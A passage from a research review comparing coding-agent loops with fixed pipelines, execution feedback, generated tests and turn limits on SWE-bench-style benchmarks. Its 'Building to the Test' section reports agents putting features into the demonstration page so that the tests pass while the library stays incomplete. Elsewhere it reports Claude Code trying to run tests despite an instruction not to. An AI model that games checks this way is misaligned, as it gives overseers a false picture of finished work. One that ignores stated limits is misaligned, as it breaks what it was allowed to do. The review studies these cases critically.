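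The other eight models did better on Python in the pipeline than in either loop. Averaged over all nine models, the pipeline resolved 39.3% of the Python issues, SWE-agent 19.3% and OpenHands 24.5%. DeepSeek-R1, one of the most extreme cases, resolved 42.2% in the pipeline, 2.0% in SWE-agent and 26.0% in OpenHands.

Part of the pipeline's lead in Python reflects the particular loops tested. Agents often used up their limit of 50 turns, sometimes without submitting anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 24.8% in the adapted SWE-agent, compared with 49.0% in a loop that Anthropic had built for it. The Python averages are therefore weak evidence against loops in general. In C++, even these loops did better than the pipeline, averaging 5.6% for SWE-agent and 6.6% for OpenHands, compared with 2.9%.

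Results also depended on how many files the fix changed. When it changed only one, the pipeline beat both loops in five of the seven languages. The pipeline also found the right files more often than OpenHands did, but turned fewer of those finds into working fixes. This suggests that repair was the bigger problem, although a pipeline with its tests intact might have repaired more.

*Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) kept the tests, adapting Agentless to reproduce Rust issues and running it on 500 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 36 issues with Agentless, 75 with SWE-agent and 106 with OpenHands. Its resolution rate with Agentless was 14 percentage points, or 66%, lower than with OpenHands.

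Nearly all of the difference came from larger patches. Across the study's four models, OpenHands resolved 48 issues with patches of up to 15 lines, and Agentless resolved 43. With patches of 16 to 150 lines, OpenHands resolved 57 and Agentless 14. With every model, Agentless patches averaged 13 to 16 lines and rarely changed a second file. Half of the human fixes in the benchmark change more than 40 lines. Agentless shows the model only short sections of code around places it has already chosen, so it is poorly suited to changes across many parts of a project.

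Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used nearly three times as many tokens in OpenHands as in Agentless, but extra tokens alone don't explain the result. OpenAI's o4-mini used almost four times as many in SWE-agent as in Agentless but resolved only 41 issues, compared with 39. Running code explains part of the gap for Claude, since disabling the step in which OpenHands reproduces the issue cut its resolve rate by 42%. Agentless reproduces issues too, but only to choose among finished patches, while an agent can use a compiler error to correct the patch it is writing.

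Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, looked at other kinds of programming work as well. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash bugs to fix, tests to write, faulty patches to revise after a code review, and style errors to correct. They compared SWE-agent with Aider, a coding tool that they class as a pipeline. (Xia and colleagues had counted Aider among the agents. It gives the model a map of the repository, asks which files to edit, and checks the edits with existing tests.)

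| Task | Number of tasks | SWE-agent | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, revise after review | 164 | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| Java, revise after review | 79 | 31.6% | 25.3% |
| C++, revise after review | 44 | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| C++, fix a bug | 112 | 8.0% | 1.8% |

In C++, SWE-agent scored three to five times as high as Aider on all four kinds of work. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that C++ requires repeated compiling, running and correcting, which a fixed sequence of steps handles badly. They did not test this explanation, and C++ fixes in their benchmark are also much longer, adding 181 lines on average, compared with 17 for Python fixes. The counts are also tiny, with nine bugs fixed by SWE-agent and two by Aider. The two tools were closer when revising Python and Java patches, perhaps because the model has less to discover when a review already describes the problem.

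### Models trained for one set-up

Training complicates all of these comparisons because a model tends to do best in the kind of set-up it was trained in, even if another would suit the task better. Kimi-Dev, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates this because its developers trained it first for a pipeline and then for a loop.

Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on about 150 billion tokens, much of it GitHub issues and code changes. They then taught it to reason at length, using examples from DeepSeek-R1. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly wrote fixes and tests and earned a reward only when they worked. Each exercise was a single step of the pipeline, with the relevant files already in the prompt, so the model got no practice there in deciding what to do next. (The earlier material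 did include some examples of agents at work.)

Kimi-Dev resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a fixed pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests per issue. Yang and colleagues then adapted it to SWE-agent, an agent loop, by training it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent. The adapted model resolved 48.6% in a single attempt of up to 100 turns.

These scores put the pipeline 11.8 points ahead of the loop. But with only one patch and one test per issue, the pipeline resolved 48.0%, which is 0.6 points, or three issues in 500, behind the loop. Its lead therefore comes entirely from extra attempts. Extra attempts also help in a loop, where at least one of ten attempts by the adapted model was correct for 74.0% of issues. The pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

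The tie is more impressive for the loop than it looks, because Kimi-Dev had far more training for the pipeline. Its training for the loop consisted only of imitating another model's work and included no training on its own successes and failures.

Yang and colleagues also tested earlier stages of the model to see which skills carried over. Without any training on SWE-agent records, the model did worse in the loop after reinforcement learning than before it. They suspect that it had become too specialized for the pipeline's format. A little training on SWE-agent records reversed the decline. The fully trained model needed about 8 million tokens of these records to match the original Qwen model trained on about 400 million. Skill at finding and fixing bugs evidently helped in both set-ups, but the model still had to learn how to work in a loop.

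This makes the low scores of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in loops harder to interpret. The scores may be low because those models lacked practice, which would make them weak evidence about whether letting a model choose its own steps is a good way to fix bugs. Results from 2026 models are probably biased in favor of loops. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares scaffolds on long tasks, notes that those two products are optimized for their own companies' models.

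A fair test would train two copies of one model with equal effort, one for a fixed pipeline and one for an agent loop, and give them the same number of attempts. Kimi-Dev comes closest to this, with equal attempts but unequal training. It finds almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified. The paper does not compare the two versions on longer fixes in languages other than Python, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained most from the loop.

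### How elaborate the loop has to be

A simple loop can work well. In mini-SWE-agent, the shell-only loop behind the leading 2026 scores, the model just alternates between reasoning and issuing commands, a pattern SWE-bench calls ReAct. Researchers still use it as a strong baseline for new agents, as in *SWE-Doctor* (2026).

The choice of loop can still matter a lot, especially for cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) tests many combinations of models and scaffolds on a range of benchmarks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models and found cases where one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After they accounted for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. However, many of the scaffolds were designed for the benchmark they were tested on and might do less well on others.

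The same scaffold could also help one model and hurt another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds for a single model in a controlled test on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. Differences between coding scaffolds may be smaller. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, only the largest gap between two scaffolds was clearly more than chance, though each scaffold had its own typical way of failing. For example, OpenHands tended to run out of turns, while OpenCode got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

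## Running code and using the results

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of execution feedback by itself, using three agents on SWE-bench issues. It kept the agent loop and let the models search, read and edit freely, blocking only the commands that run the project. Blocking execution barely changed how many issues the agents resolved.

### Agents that can edit code but not run it

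Agents run tests often when allowed to. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of SWE-bench attempts, covering four scaffolds and twelve models. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent averaged 2.0 runs, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands averaged 18.7. Runs late in an attempt succeeded more often than early ones, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents come to understand the bug better. The difference may also just reflect the order of work, since agents often begin by reproducing the bug, and a test that does this is supposed to fail.

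In the experiment, three agents each tried to repair 200 issues under five levels of access to code execution, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The issues were the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. The two commercial agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. The third was the open-source OpenCode, running Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

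At the lowest level, the researchers instructed the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and left out the software the project depends on so most attempts to disobey would crash. The agent could still search and edit files and run one-line Python commands that didn't need the project. At the next two levels, it had a budget of 1 or 3 points; a test run used 1 point and a script used 0.3. At the fourth level, it could run anything, but the researchers reminded it in the prompt that each run has a cost. The fifth level had no restrictions.

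| Agent | 100 issues from | No execution | 1 point | 3 points | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

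The two commercial agents averaged 69.75% with unlimited execution and 68.5% without it, a loss of 1.25 points, or about 2% of their score.

For Claude Code, the savings were much larger than the loss. Without execution, it used 56% fewer tokens per issue on Lite (about 69,000 instead of 158,000) and 48% less time (531 seconds instead of 1,028), while resolving one fewer issue in a hundred. On Verified, it used 62% fewer tokens and 54% less time. Codex saved only 13.5% of its tokens on Lite and 1% on Verified, probably because it ran tests only about three times per issue with no limit, compared with about nine for Claude Code. Banning execution also spares developers from maintaining a machine image with the right language version and libraries for every project.

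### Why losing the tests cost so little

Lin and colleagues argue that running code did little to help the agents find the bug. On issues that an agent resolved both with and without execution, Claude Code and Codex edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in either condition. A high rate is expected here, because a patch that passes the hidden tests almost has to change the right file. The failures are more informative, and in those the two agents still reached a right file in 85% to 91% of cases, with execution making a difference of less than two percentage points.

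Claude Code ran something before its first edit on 55% of the issues it resolved both ways. Only about half of those runs printed anything that pointed to the fault, such as a file path or line number. Many of the rest crashed because of environment problems or just reported success.

Most patches also didn't go through a cycle of testing and revision. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit, depending on the agent and the condition. Agents could still use the results of running code in that edit. With unlimited execution, 54% of Claude Code's attempts had a single edit, and 67.5% included a change made after running code. At least a fifth of its attempts must therefore belong to both groups, with the agent running code before making its only edit.

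The study's last argument is that an agent's own tests can falsely reassure it. Among failed cases in which the agent tested its patch, those tests had passed at least once in 81% of Claude Code's cases and 100% of Codex's. At that point, the tests gave the agent no reason to keep working.

I would treat these two percentages with some caution. A case counts if any run after the first edit passed, even if that run tested something trivial. The percentages are also based on 84 and 55 failed cases, which don't match the 58 and 48 that the same paper lists as failing in both conditions. And some of these patches may have been correct, because OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict when they were written to check one particular change. Still, an agent that tests its own reading of an issue can clearly pass its tests and be wrong.

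### How large a benefit the study could have missed

None of the differences between no execution and unlimited execution was statistically significant, but each comparison used only 100 issues, so this alone is weak evidence of no difference. Pooling the commercial agents is more informative.

The two agents attempted 200 issues each, which makes 400 pairs of attempts, one with execution and one without. In 363 pairs, both attempts succeeded or both failed. In 21 pairs only the attempt with execution succeeded, and in 16 only the attempt without it did. The gap is (21 − 16)/400, or 1.25 points. Its standard error depends mainly on how many pairs disagree:

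√(21 + 16 − (21 − 16)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.0152, or 1.52 points

A 95% confidence interval for the effect of execution runs from −1.7 to 4.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit that would mean resolving 21 more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. If the true benefit had been 4.3 points, the study would have had about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

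This calculation treats all 400 pairs as independent, but the two agents worked on the same issues. If both agents always gained or lost on the same issues, the pairs would carry only as much information as 200 independent pairs, and the interval would widen to about −3.0 to 5.5. Either way, a benefit of ten points is implausible for these agents and issues, but three or four points is plausible. Developers of leading models compete over differences of that size.

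The pooled figure also doesn't show some of the uncertainty about each agent. Claude Code's gap was 2.0 points (interval −3.0 to 7.0) and Codex's was 0.5 (interval −2.7 to 3.7), so execution could matter a fair amount for Claude Code and hardly at all for Codex.

Many of the 37 pairs that disagree may be due to luck, so they may not show which bugs need testing. They make up 9% of all pairs, and about the same share of outcomes changed when Sam-Bodden repeated a run with identical prompts. Lin and colleagues ran each agent once per issue in each condition, so they can't separate the effect of running code on a particular bug from the variation between identical runs.

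### The choice of issues and the strictness of the ban

The first 100 issues in a list are not a random sample. SWE-bench identifiers begin with the project's name, so if the lists are alphabetical, most of the issues would come from a few projects near the start, especially Django. The study's projects include Django, Flask, Requests and SymPy, but even a more varied sample would share the benchmark's bias towards short Python fixes. For 62 of the 100 Verified issues, the human fix changes a single block of code.

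Execution raised Claude Code's score from 72.6% to 79.0% on bugs where the human fix had a single block, but lowered it from 46.2% to 23.1% where the fix had four or more. Lin and colleagues conclude that execution does not become more valuable as bugs get more complex. But the second group has only 13 issues, which is far too few to settle the question. Claude Code resolved six of them without execution and three with it, while Codex did equally well both ways. On Rust issues, where fixes are longer, OpenHands did depend heavily on reproducing the bug.

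The ban was also incomplete. Despite the prompt, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue. About 0.4 runs per issue returned a usable pass or fail, compared with about five when it had no limit. Codex almost never tried. The researchers repeated Claude Code's Verified run with software that blocked the test commands, and it resolved 63 issues, compared with 67 with unlimited execution. Using this result raises the average gap for the commercial agents only from 1.25 to 1.5 points.

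The budgets in the middle of the table restricted the agents much less. With a budget of one point, enough for a single test run, Claude Code started more than six runs per issue and OpenCode started 11 to 13, about as many as it did with no limit. These columns mostly show the effect of mentioning a budget in the prompt. OpenCode got its best scores with the one-point budget. The study attributes this to a single well-chosen run, but its run counts don't support that. A more convincing part of the explanation is that test output filled the small model's 65,000-token context. OpenCode produced a patch for 74 of the 100 Lite issues with the one-point budget and for only 50 with unlimited execution.

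### What memorization could hide

Memorization could also shrink the gap, since a model that has memorized a fix gains little from testing it. Lin and colleagues give two pieces of evidence against this. The patches an agent wrote with and without execution were identical only 24% of the time for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which suggests that the agents weren't reproducing memorized fixes. OpenCode also showed no gap on Verified, even though its model finished training before that benchmark came out.

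Both checks are weak. The issues and fixes were public long before Verified came out, so a model that predates the benchmark could still have trained on its contents. OpenCode also resolved only 12 of the 200 issues in both conditions, so its results are weak evidence of what stronger agents have memorized.

A model can remember how a repair works and write it differently each time, so comparing finished patches detects only whether it recalled the actual lines. Chen and colleagues, who disguised repositories to measure memorization, also showed models issue descriptions a piece at a time, without any code. They recorded separately whether a model recalled the affected files, the logic of the repair or the actual lines.

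Memorization seems to matter most on the hardest issues, where testing might otherwise help. *BenchChecker* found that with contaminated issues excluded, the ten best systems on the Verified leaderboard each lost more than 20% of their score on issues that should take a developer one to four hours, and less than 10% on shorter ones. Running code also can't supply details that the hidden tests require but the issue description omits. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that saw an issue in training have an advantage on vague ones because they know such details.

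*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review from 2024 in which about a third of successful patches had their solution in the issue text or comments. An agent that can copy the fix from the bug report has less need to experiment. Repeating the ban with disguised repositories and issues that don't reveal the solution would better test how much agents need to run code.

### Changing the tests or the tools

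Other experiments that sound similar still let agents run code. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied whether agents benefit from writing new test files. They changed mini-SWE-agent's prompt and compared the results with public runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. Agents could still run the project's existing tests and do other checks from the command line.

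GPT-5.2 normally writes a new test file on 2.4% of issues. When the prompt asked for one, it wrote one on nearly every issue and used 20% more output tokens, but the number of issues it resolved stayed at 359. Of the individual issues, 27 went from failure to success and another 27 went from success to failure. With the same request, Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 resolved issues to 366.

The researchers asked two other models to stop writing test files. Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 317 resolved issues to 304, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 300 to 291. Neither drop is significant by itself. Pooling them as with the commercial agents above gives a loss of 2.2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.0. Input tokens fell by 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek. The models sometimes wrote test files anyway, and some of the public runs used an older version of the scaffold, so the prompt may not account for the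 whole difference.

The contents of the test files suggest why they matter so little to the score. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value. Agents apparently use these files mostly to see what the program does, which they can do without creating a file.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, changed the tools instead. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 in three versions. One had its normal tools. Another had the shell and tools for reading files, but no editing tools. The third had only `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell commands, so it had to do everything by running code, including opening and editing files. All three versions could run any code, with no ban like the one in Lin and colleagues' study.

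Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench issues and 93 computing tasks, three times in each version. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between the single tool and its cheapest alternative. Costs varied much more. On SWE-bench, the single tool made Codex 20% cheaper because one script could replace several tool calls. Claude Code, however, wrote 40% more output tokens with the single tool, partly because it had to write every edit as a script. The experiment shows that the format of an agent's tools affects its cost, but it did not measure how well an agent would do without running code.

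| Study | What changed | What the agent could still run | Issues resolved on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Prompt and environment blocked tests and project scripts | One-line Python commands | 1.25 points lower |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues | Prompt asked two models not to write test files | Existing tests and short checks | 2.2 points lower |
| Yang, Yu and Desell | One code-running tool replaced all others | Anything | 1.7 points lower (Claude Code), 0.3 higher (Codex) |

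Only the first of these measures how much performance an agent loses without execution feedback, and it covers only bug fixing. Lin and colleagues expect execution to matter more for tasks such as making a program faster, where only a measurement can show whether a change worked.

### What better tests are worth

If agents gain little from running code because they write poor tests, better tests should increase the gain. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ExecCritic* by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads the issue and writes a test without seeing any patch, and a program checks that the test fails on the original code. The second then writes a patch but can't change the test. If the patch fails, the second agent sees the test output and can revise the patch up to five times.

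One example is a Django function that should reject a value of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the value counted as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so the patched function accepted one. An agent that misses this case when it writes the patch will probably miss it when it writes the test too. Here the separate test included an empty list and failed, and the second agent corrected the condition.

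The table shows the resolve rates, averaged over three runs.

| Test supplied after the first patch | GPT-5.6 on Verified | GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.5-35B on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Written by Qwen3.5-35B | not tested | not tested | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

Qwen did worse with tests it wrote itself than with no tests. Only 22% of its tests failed on the original code and passed with the human fix, as valid tests should, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. A wrong test can lead an agent to replace a correct patch with an incorrect one. Extra computation alone doesn't explain these results, because Qwen's score fell even though it also got extra rounds of revision.

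Training helped with this weakness. Tao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen to write tests and another to repair code. After training, 62% of the tests were valid, and feedback from the tests raised the repair agent's score from 68.3% to 72.6%.

Models often write poor tests. *REAgent* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked a model for tests, an average of 13% were correct, judged against the human fix. A more careful method raised this to between 23% and 46%. The tests that GPT-4o wrote for Agentless were also unreliable.

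On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 gained only 0.7 points from its own tests, although feedback from the hidden tests would have added almost 12. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of what a Pro task requires. A typical Pro task has three hidden tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one for a typical Verified task. Good feedback may therefore help more on longer tasks but also be harder for an agent to produce. The hidden tests also reveal part of the answer, and an agent working on a real bug would not have them, so their gains show what ideal feedback could add.

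### Passing tests and finishing the work

Even the official tests are an incomplete check. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 Verified issues. They didn't know whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

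Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had already accepted. They approved 68%. With results adjusted for that baseline, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents' average score was 24 points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the automated one, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

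Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug. Better tests could reveal the broken code and missing fixes, which an agent could then correct. But behavioral tests don't detect verbose or misplaced code, so running more of them won't make such a patch acceptable. An agent that stops when its tests pass may therefore stop well before a maintainer would accept its patch.

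METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents submitted once, without the feedback that a human contributor would get and respond to, and the reviewers worked without their usual automated checks. The maintainers mostly agreed with the tests about bad patches. For 27 issues, they reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found an acceptable patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but it concentrated on tasks that its model kept failing, and maintainers can reject a working patch for its style.

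This also affects how to read the 1.25-point gap. Lin and colleagues counted a patch as successful if it passed the official tests, and no maintainer compared the two sets of patches. Their figures therefore would not show whether agents write cleaner or clumsier patches when they can run code.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, show how much test scores can overstate the completeness of an agent's work when it has the official tests from the start. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in another web framework, and scored it with 222 tests of the table's behavior. Because a library does nothing by itself, the tests run on a demonstration page that is supposed to use it. In six runs without access to the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve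 more runs, the agents could run the tests and see which had failed, but could not see the test code. One agent never used the tests and passed 161, while the other eleven passed 221 or 222.

This is a much larger gain than anything in the bug-fixing studies. The tests covered many behaviors, and the agents without them had checked their work with tests that missed most of the interactive behaviors. But in seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the agent had built at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was either unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the library's code for resizing columns in one GPT-5.5 run, which still passed all 29 resizing tests. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

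Some prompts told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid, not the goal. With that warning, Claude used its library properly in all three runs. GPT-5.5 ran the tests in two of its three runs, and both times it built sorting, selection and resizing into the demonstration page instead of using the library's versions.

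## More reasoning, more steps and more attempts

An agent usually uses far more tokens than a model that answers once. A fairer comparison would give a model without a loop the same number of tokens, either to reason longer before it answers or to answer many times. The agent's own token use also needs checking, because the last turns of a run can use many tokens without changing the result. No study described here compares agents and single answers at exactly equal token use, so the best evidence is how much each way of using more tokens improves results.

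### Longer reasoning, with and without code

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the best-known case of a model's own reasoning replacing a system that people had built around it. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. Its six problems were worth 600 points in total, and each was divided into separately scored subtasks. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

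OpenAI first entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming, with a hand-built selection procedure. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with 256 random test inputs. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every input, since they probably used equivalent methods. It then ranked the groups by a learned score, with penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best programs, starting with the hardest subtasks. o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile.

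OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the same problems with a much simpler procedure. It sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

o3 ran code while it reasoned, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain this result. It tested its programs on the example cases and revised them. When a solution was hard to check, it often also wrote a slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs. Each solution therefore came from a small agent loop with execution feedback. o1-ioi could run programs too, and o3 had more training and newer data. The result still suggests that a model can learn a checking strategy that works better than one designed by hand, but it doesn't show how o3 would have done without running code.

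Reasoning is easier to separate from code execution in o1-preview, an earlier model in the same paper, because OpenAI had not trained it to execute code. Its rating on the contest site CodeForces was 1258, which beats 62% of competitors, compared with 808 (11%) for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists o1-preview at 41.3% and GPT-4o at 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, both in a fixed pipeline. The reasoning model therefore scored about 8 points higher on real bugs without a loop, although differences in training may account for some of that.

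Hand-built procedures also remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used grouping and ranking much like o1-ioi's to bring the open model gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined a specially trained model with a procedure that refines solutions over several rounds, and reached gold on the same contest with 50 submissions.

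### What the last turns buy

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to work in OpenHands and tested it with different limits on the number of turns it could take. It resolved 34.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 30 turns and 36.6% with a limit of 75, a gain of 13 issues out of 500. Most of that gain came between 30 and 45 turns. Because every turn resends the conversation, a run that uses all 75 turns processes roughly six times as many tokens as one that stops at 30. However, the model may have been poorly prepared to use the extra turns, because the runs it was trained on were also limited to 30.

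Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested turn limits on three stronger models. They first ran each model on 100 Verified issues in ByteDance's Trae Agent with no turn limit, then set limits based on how many turns those runs took. A limit at the 75th percentile, for example, gave Claude 4 Sonnet about 64 turns, enough for three-quarters of its original runs to finish. After each turn, the scaffold showed the model how many turns it had left.

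| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Total cost | Cost of each additional issue resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60% | 26% | 49% | $484 | $3.59 |
| 50th percentile | 63% | 52% | 57% | $630 | $3.94 |
| 75th percentile | 71% | 65% | 57% | $775 | $6.90 |
| None | 75% | 63% | 62% | $1,315 | $77 |

The last column divides the extra cost in each row by the number of extra issues the three models together resolved. Removing the 75th-percentile limit added $540 and only seven resolved issues. Another set of runs could easily change that number, but even 20 extra issues would have cost $27 each. The 75th-percentile limit cut costs by 24% to 68%, depending on the model. Tighter limits hurt performance considerably. At the 25th percentile, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 19 turns and produced no patch for 63 of the 100 issues.

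The reminders probably explain why moderate limits did so little harm. Gao and Peng estimated the effect of a limit without reminders by counting every unlimited run that exceeded it as a failure. At the 25th percentile, Claude would then have resolved 24% of the issues instead of 60%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reminders, because an agent under a limit could have up to three tries at producing a patch. Still, a model reminded of its limit evidently skips steps it would otherwise take, and many of those steps are unnecessary. Costs fell by another 12% to 24% when Gao and Peng started agents at the 50th percentile and extended the limit to the 75th only for runs that needed it. The three models resolved 193 issues in total either way.

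#### Why returns diminish

This is partly because runs on easy issues finish early. The runs still going after 60 turns are mostly on issues that are hard for the model, and many of them will fail however long they last.

Another part is work that continues after the patch is finished. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs and scored the patch at intermediate steps with the hidden tests. The open model Qwen3.6-27B issued another 18 commands after its own tests first passed, mostly for more tests, new test scripts and cleanup. With mini-SWE-agent, 42% of what those runs cost went on this extra work, and with SWE-agent the share was 66%. In 80% to 87% of those mini-SWE-agent runs, the model then submitted the patch it already had.

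Stopping at that point can lower the score, though. The effect depends on how often a rule stops a run early, how often the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and whether those changes would have fixed more patches than they broke. Early stopping lowered SWE-agent's score by 2.8 points and mini-SWE-agent's by only 0.3, mainly because SWE-agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping early raised the score.

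A rule that waited for the same patch to pass twice before ending the run saved 23% of the cost in 386 new runs and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point. Yang, Xue and colleagues had set out in advance to show that the loss was under 2 points, but the data were not precise enough to do so. They also calculated that an observer who could see the hidden test results would save 73% to 90% of the cost by ending each run at the ideal moment. About half of that saving came from stopping as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning runs that never succeeded. An agent can't know for certain that a patch is correct or that a run will fail, but *EET* (2026) got some of the savings by using experience from earlier issues to decide when to stop. With GPT-5-mini, it cut Trae Agent's cost by 28% without changing its 66.2% resolve rate.

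Long runs can also fail because early mistakes lead to more mistakes. Gao and Peng describe a SymPy issue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed in 35 turns under a limit, by adding one check to a class called `String`. Without a limit, it misread an early error message and spent 82 turns rewriting the class and its parents. Each rewrite caused new errors, which it then tried to fix, and its final patch was wrong. By then, the conversation it reread at every turn was full of failed theories. The limit may not explain the difference, since the successful run ended well before reaching it, and two runs of the same agent often differ by chance. Accumulated errors matter more on longer tasks than these.

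Each turn also costs more as the conversation grows. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool outputs accounted for 4%. A typical output was 118 to 286 tokens long. Providers charge less for text they have already stored, and ignoring that discount would overstate the cost of a loop about sevenfold on average.

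A turn limit that suits one agent can be much too low for another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent with a 60-turn limit, which cut off 112 runs. Of those, 108 completed successfully when repeated with a 120-turn limit. The runs covered only five issues, all of which Kimi K3 usually solves, and the ones that hit the limit tended to start from sparse descriptions. An agent that starts with less information needs more turns to gather it, so under a strict limit, a failure caused by missing information would look like inability.

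Further attempts also keep helping for longer when a task has no clear finish. In *PerfAgent* (2026), an agent repeatedly made existing code faster, with measurements after each version. On a budget of $5 per task, the average speedup was 1.70 times after one version, 2.49 after two, 2.64 after three and 2.67 after five. The average levelled off partly because the money ran out, since 89 tasks had a first version and only six had a fifth. With $10 per task, the average speedup reached 4.02 times.

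### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend a large budget without a loop is to ask for many answers. Suppose each attempt at an issue succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a hypothetical model resolves an issue 20% of the time in a single answer and 75% of the time as an agent, and one agent run costs as much as ten single answers. The probability that at least one of ten single answers is correct is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so single answers seem to do better on an equal budget. They also have diminishing returns, since the second attempt adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success and the tenth adds fewer than 3.

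The 89% figure holds only if every issue is equally hard. When difficulty varies, putting the average score into the formula overstates the success rate over several attempts. For example, a model that always resolves the same fifth of the issues and never resolves the rest scores 20% with either one attempt or ten. Real models fall between these two cases. The adapted Kimi-Dev resolved 48.6% of issues with one attempt and 74.0% with ten, while the formula would predict 99.9% with ten.

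Repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason. If the issue text is misleading, every attempt may fix the wrong behavior. A model that had never seen the exact warning text required by the scikit-learn test would fail that test in almost any number of attempts. An agent that can look something up or run an experiment may be able to correct such a shared error, while generating more answers from the same prompt mostly repeats it.

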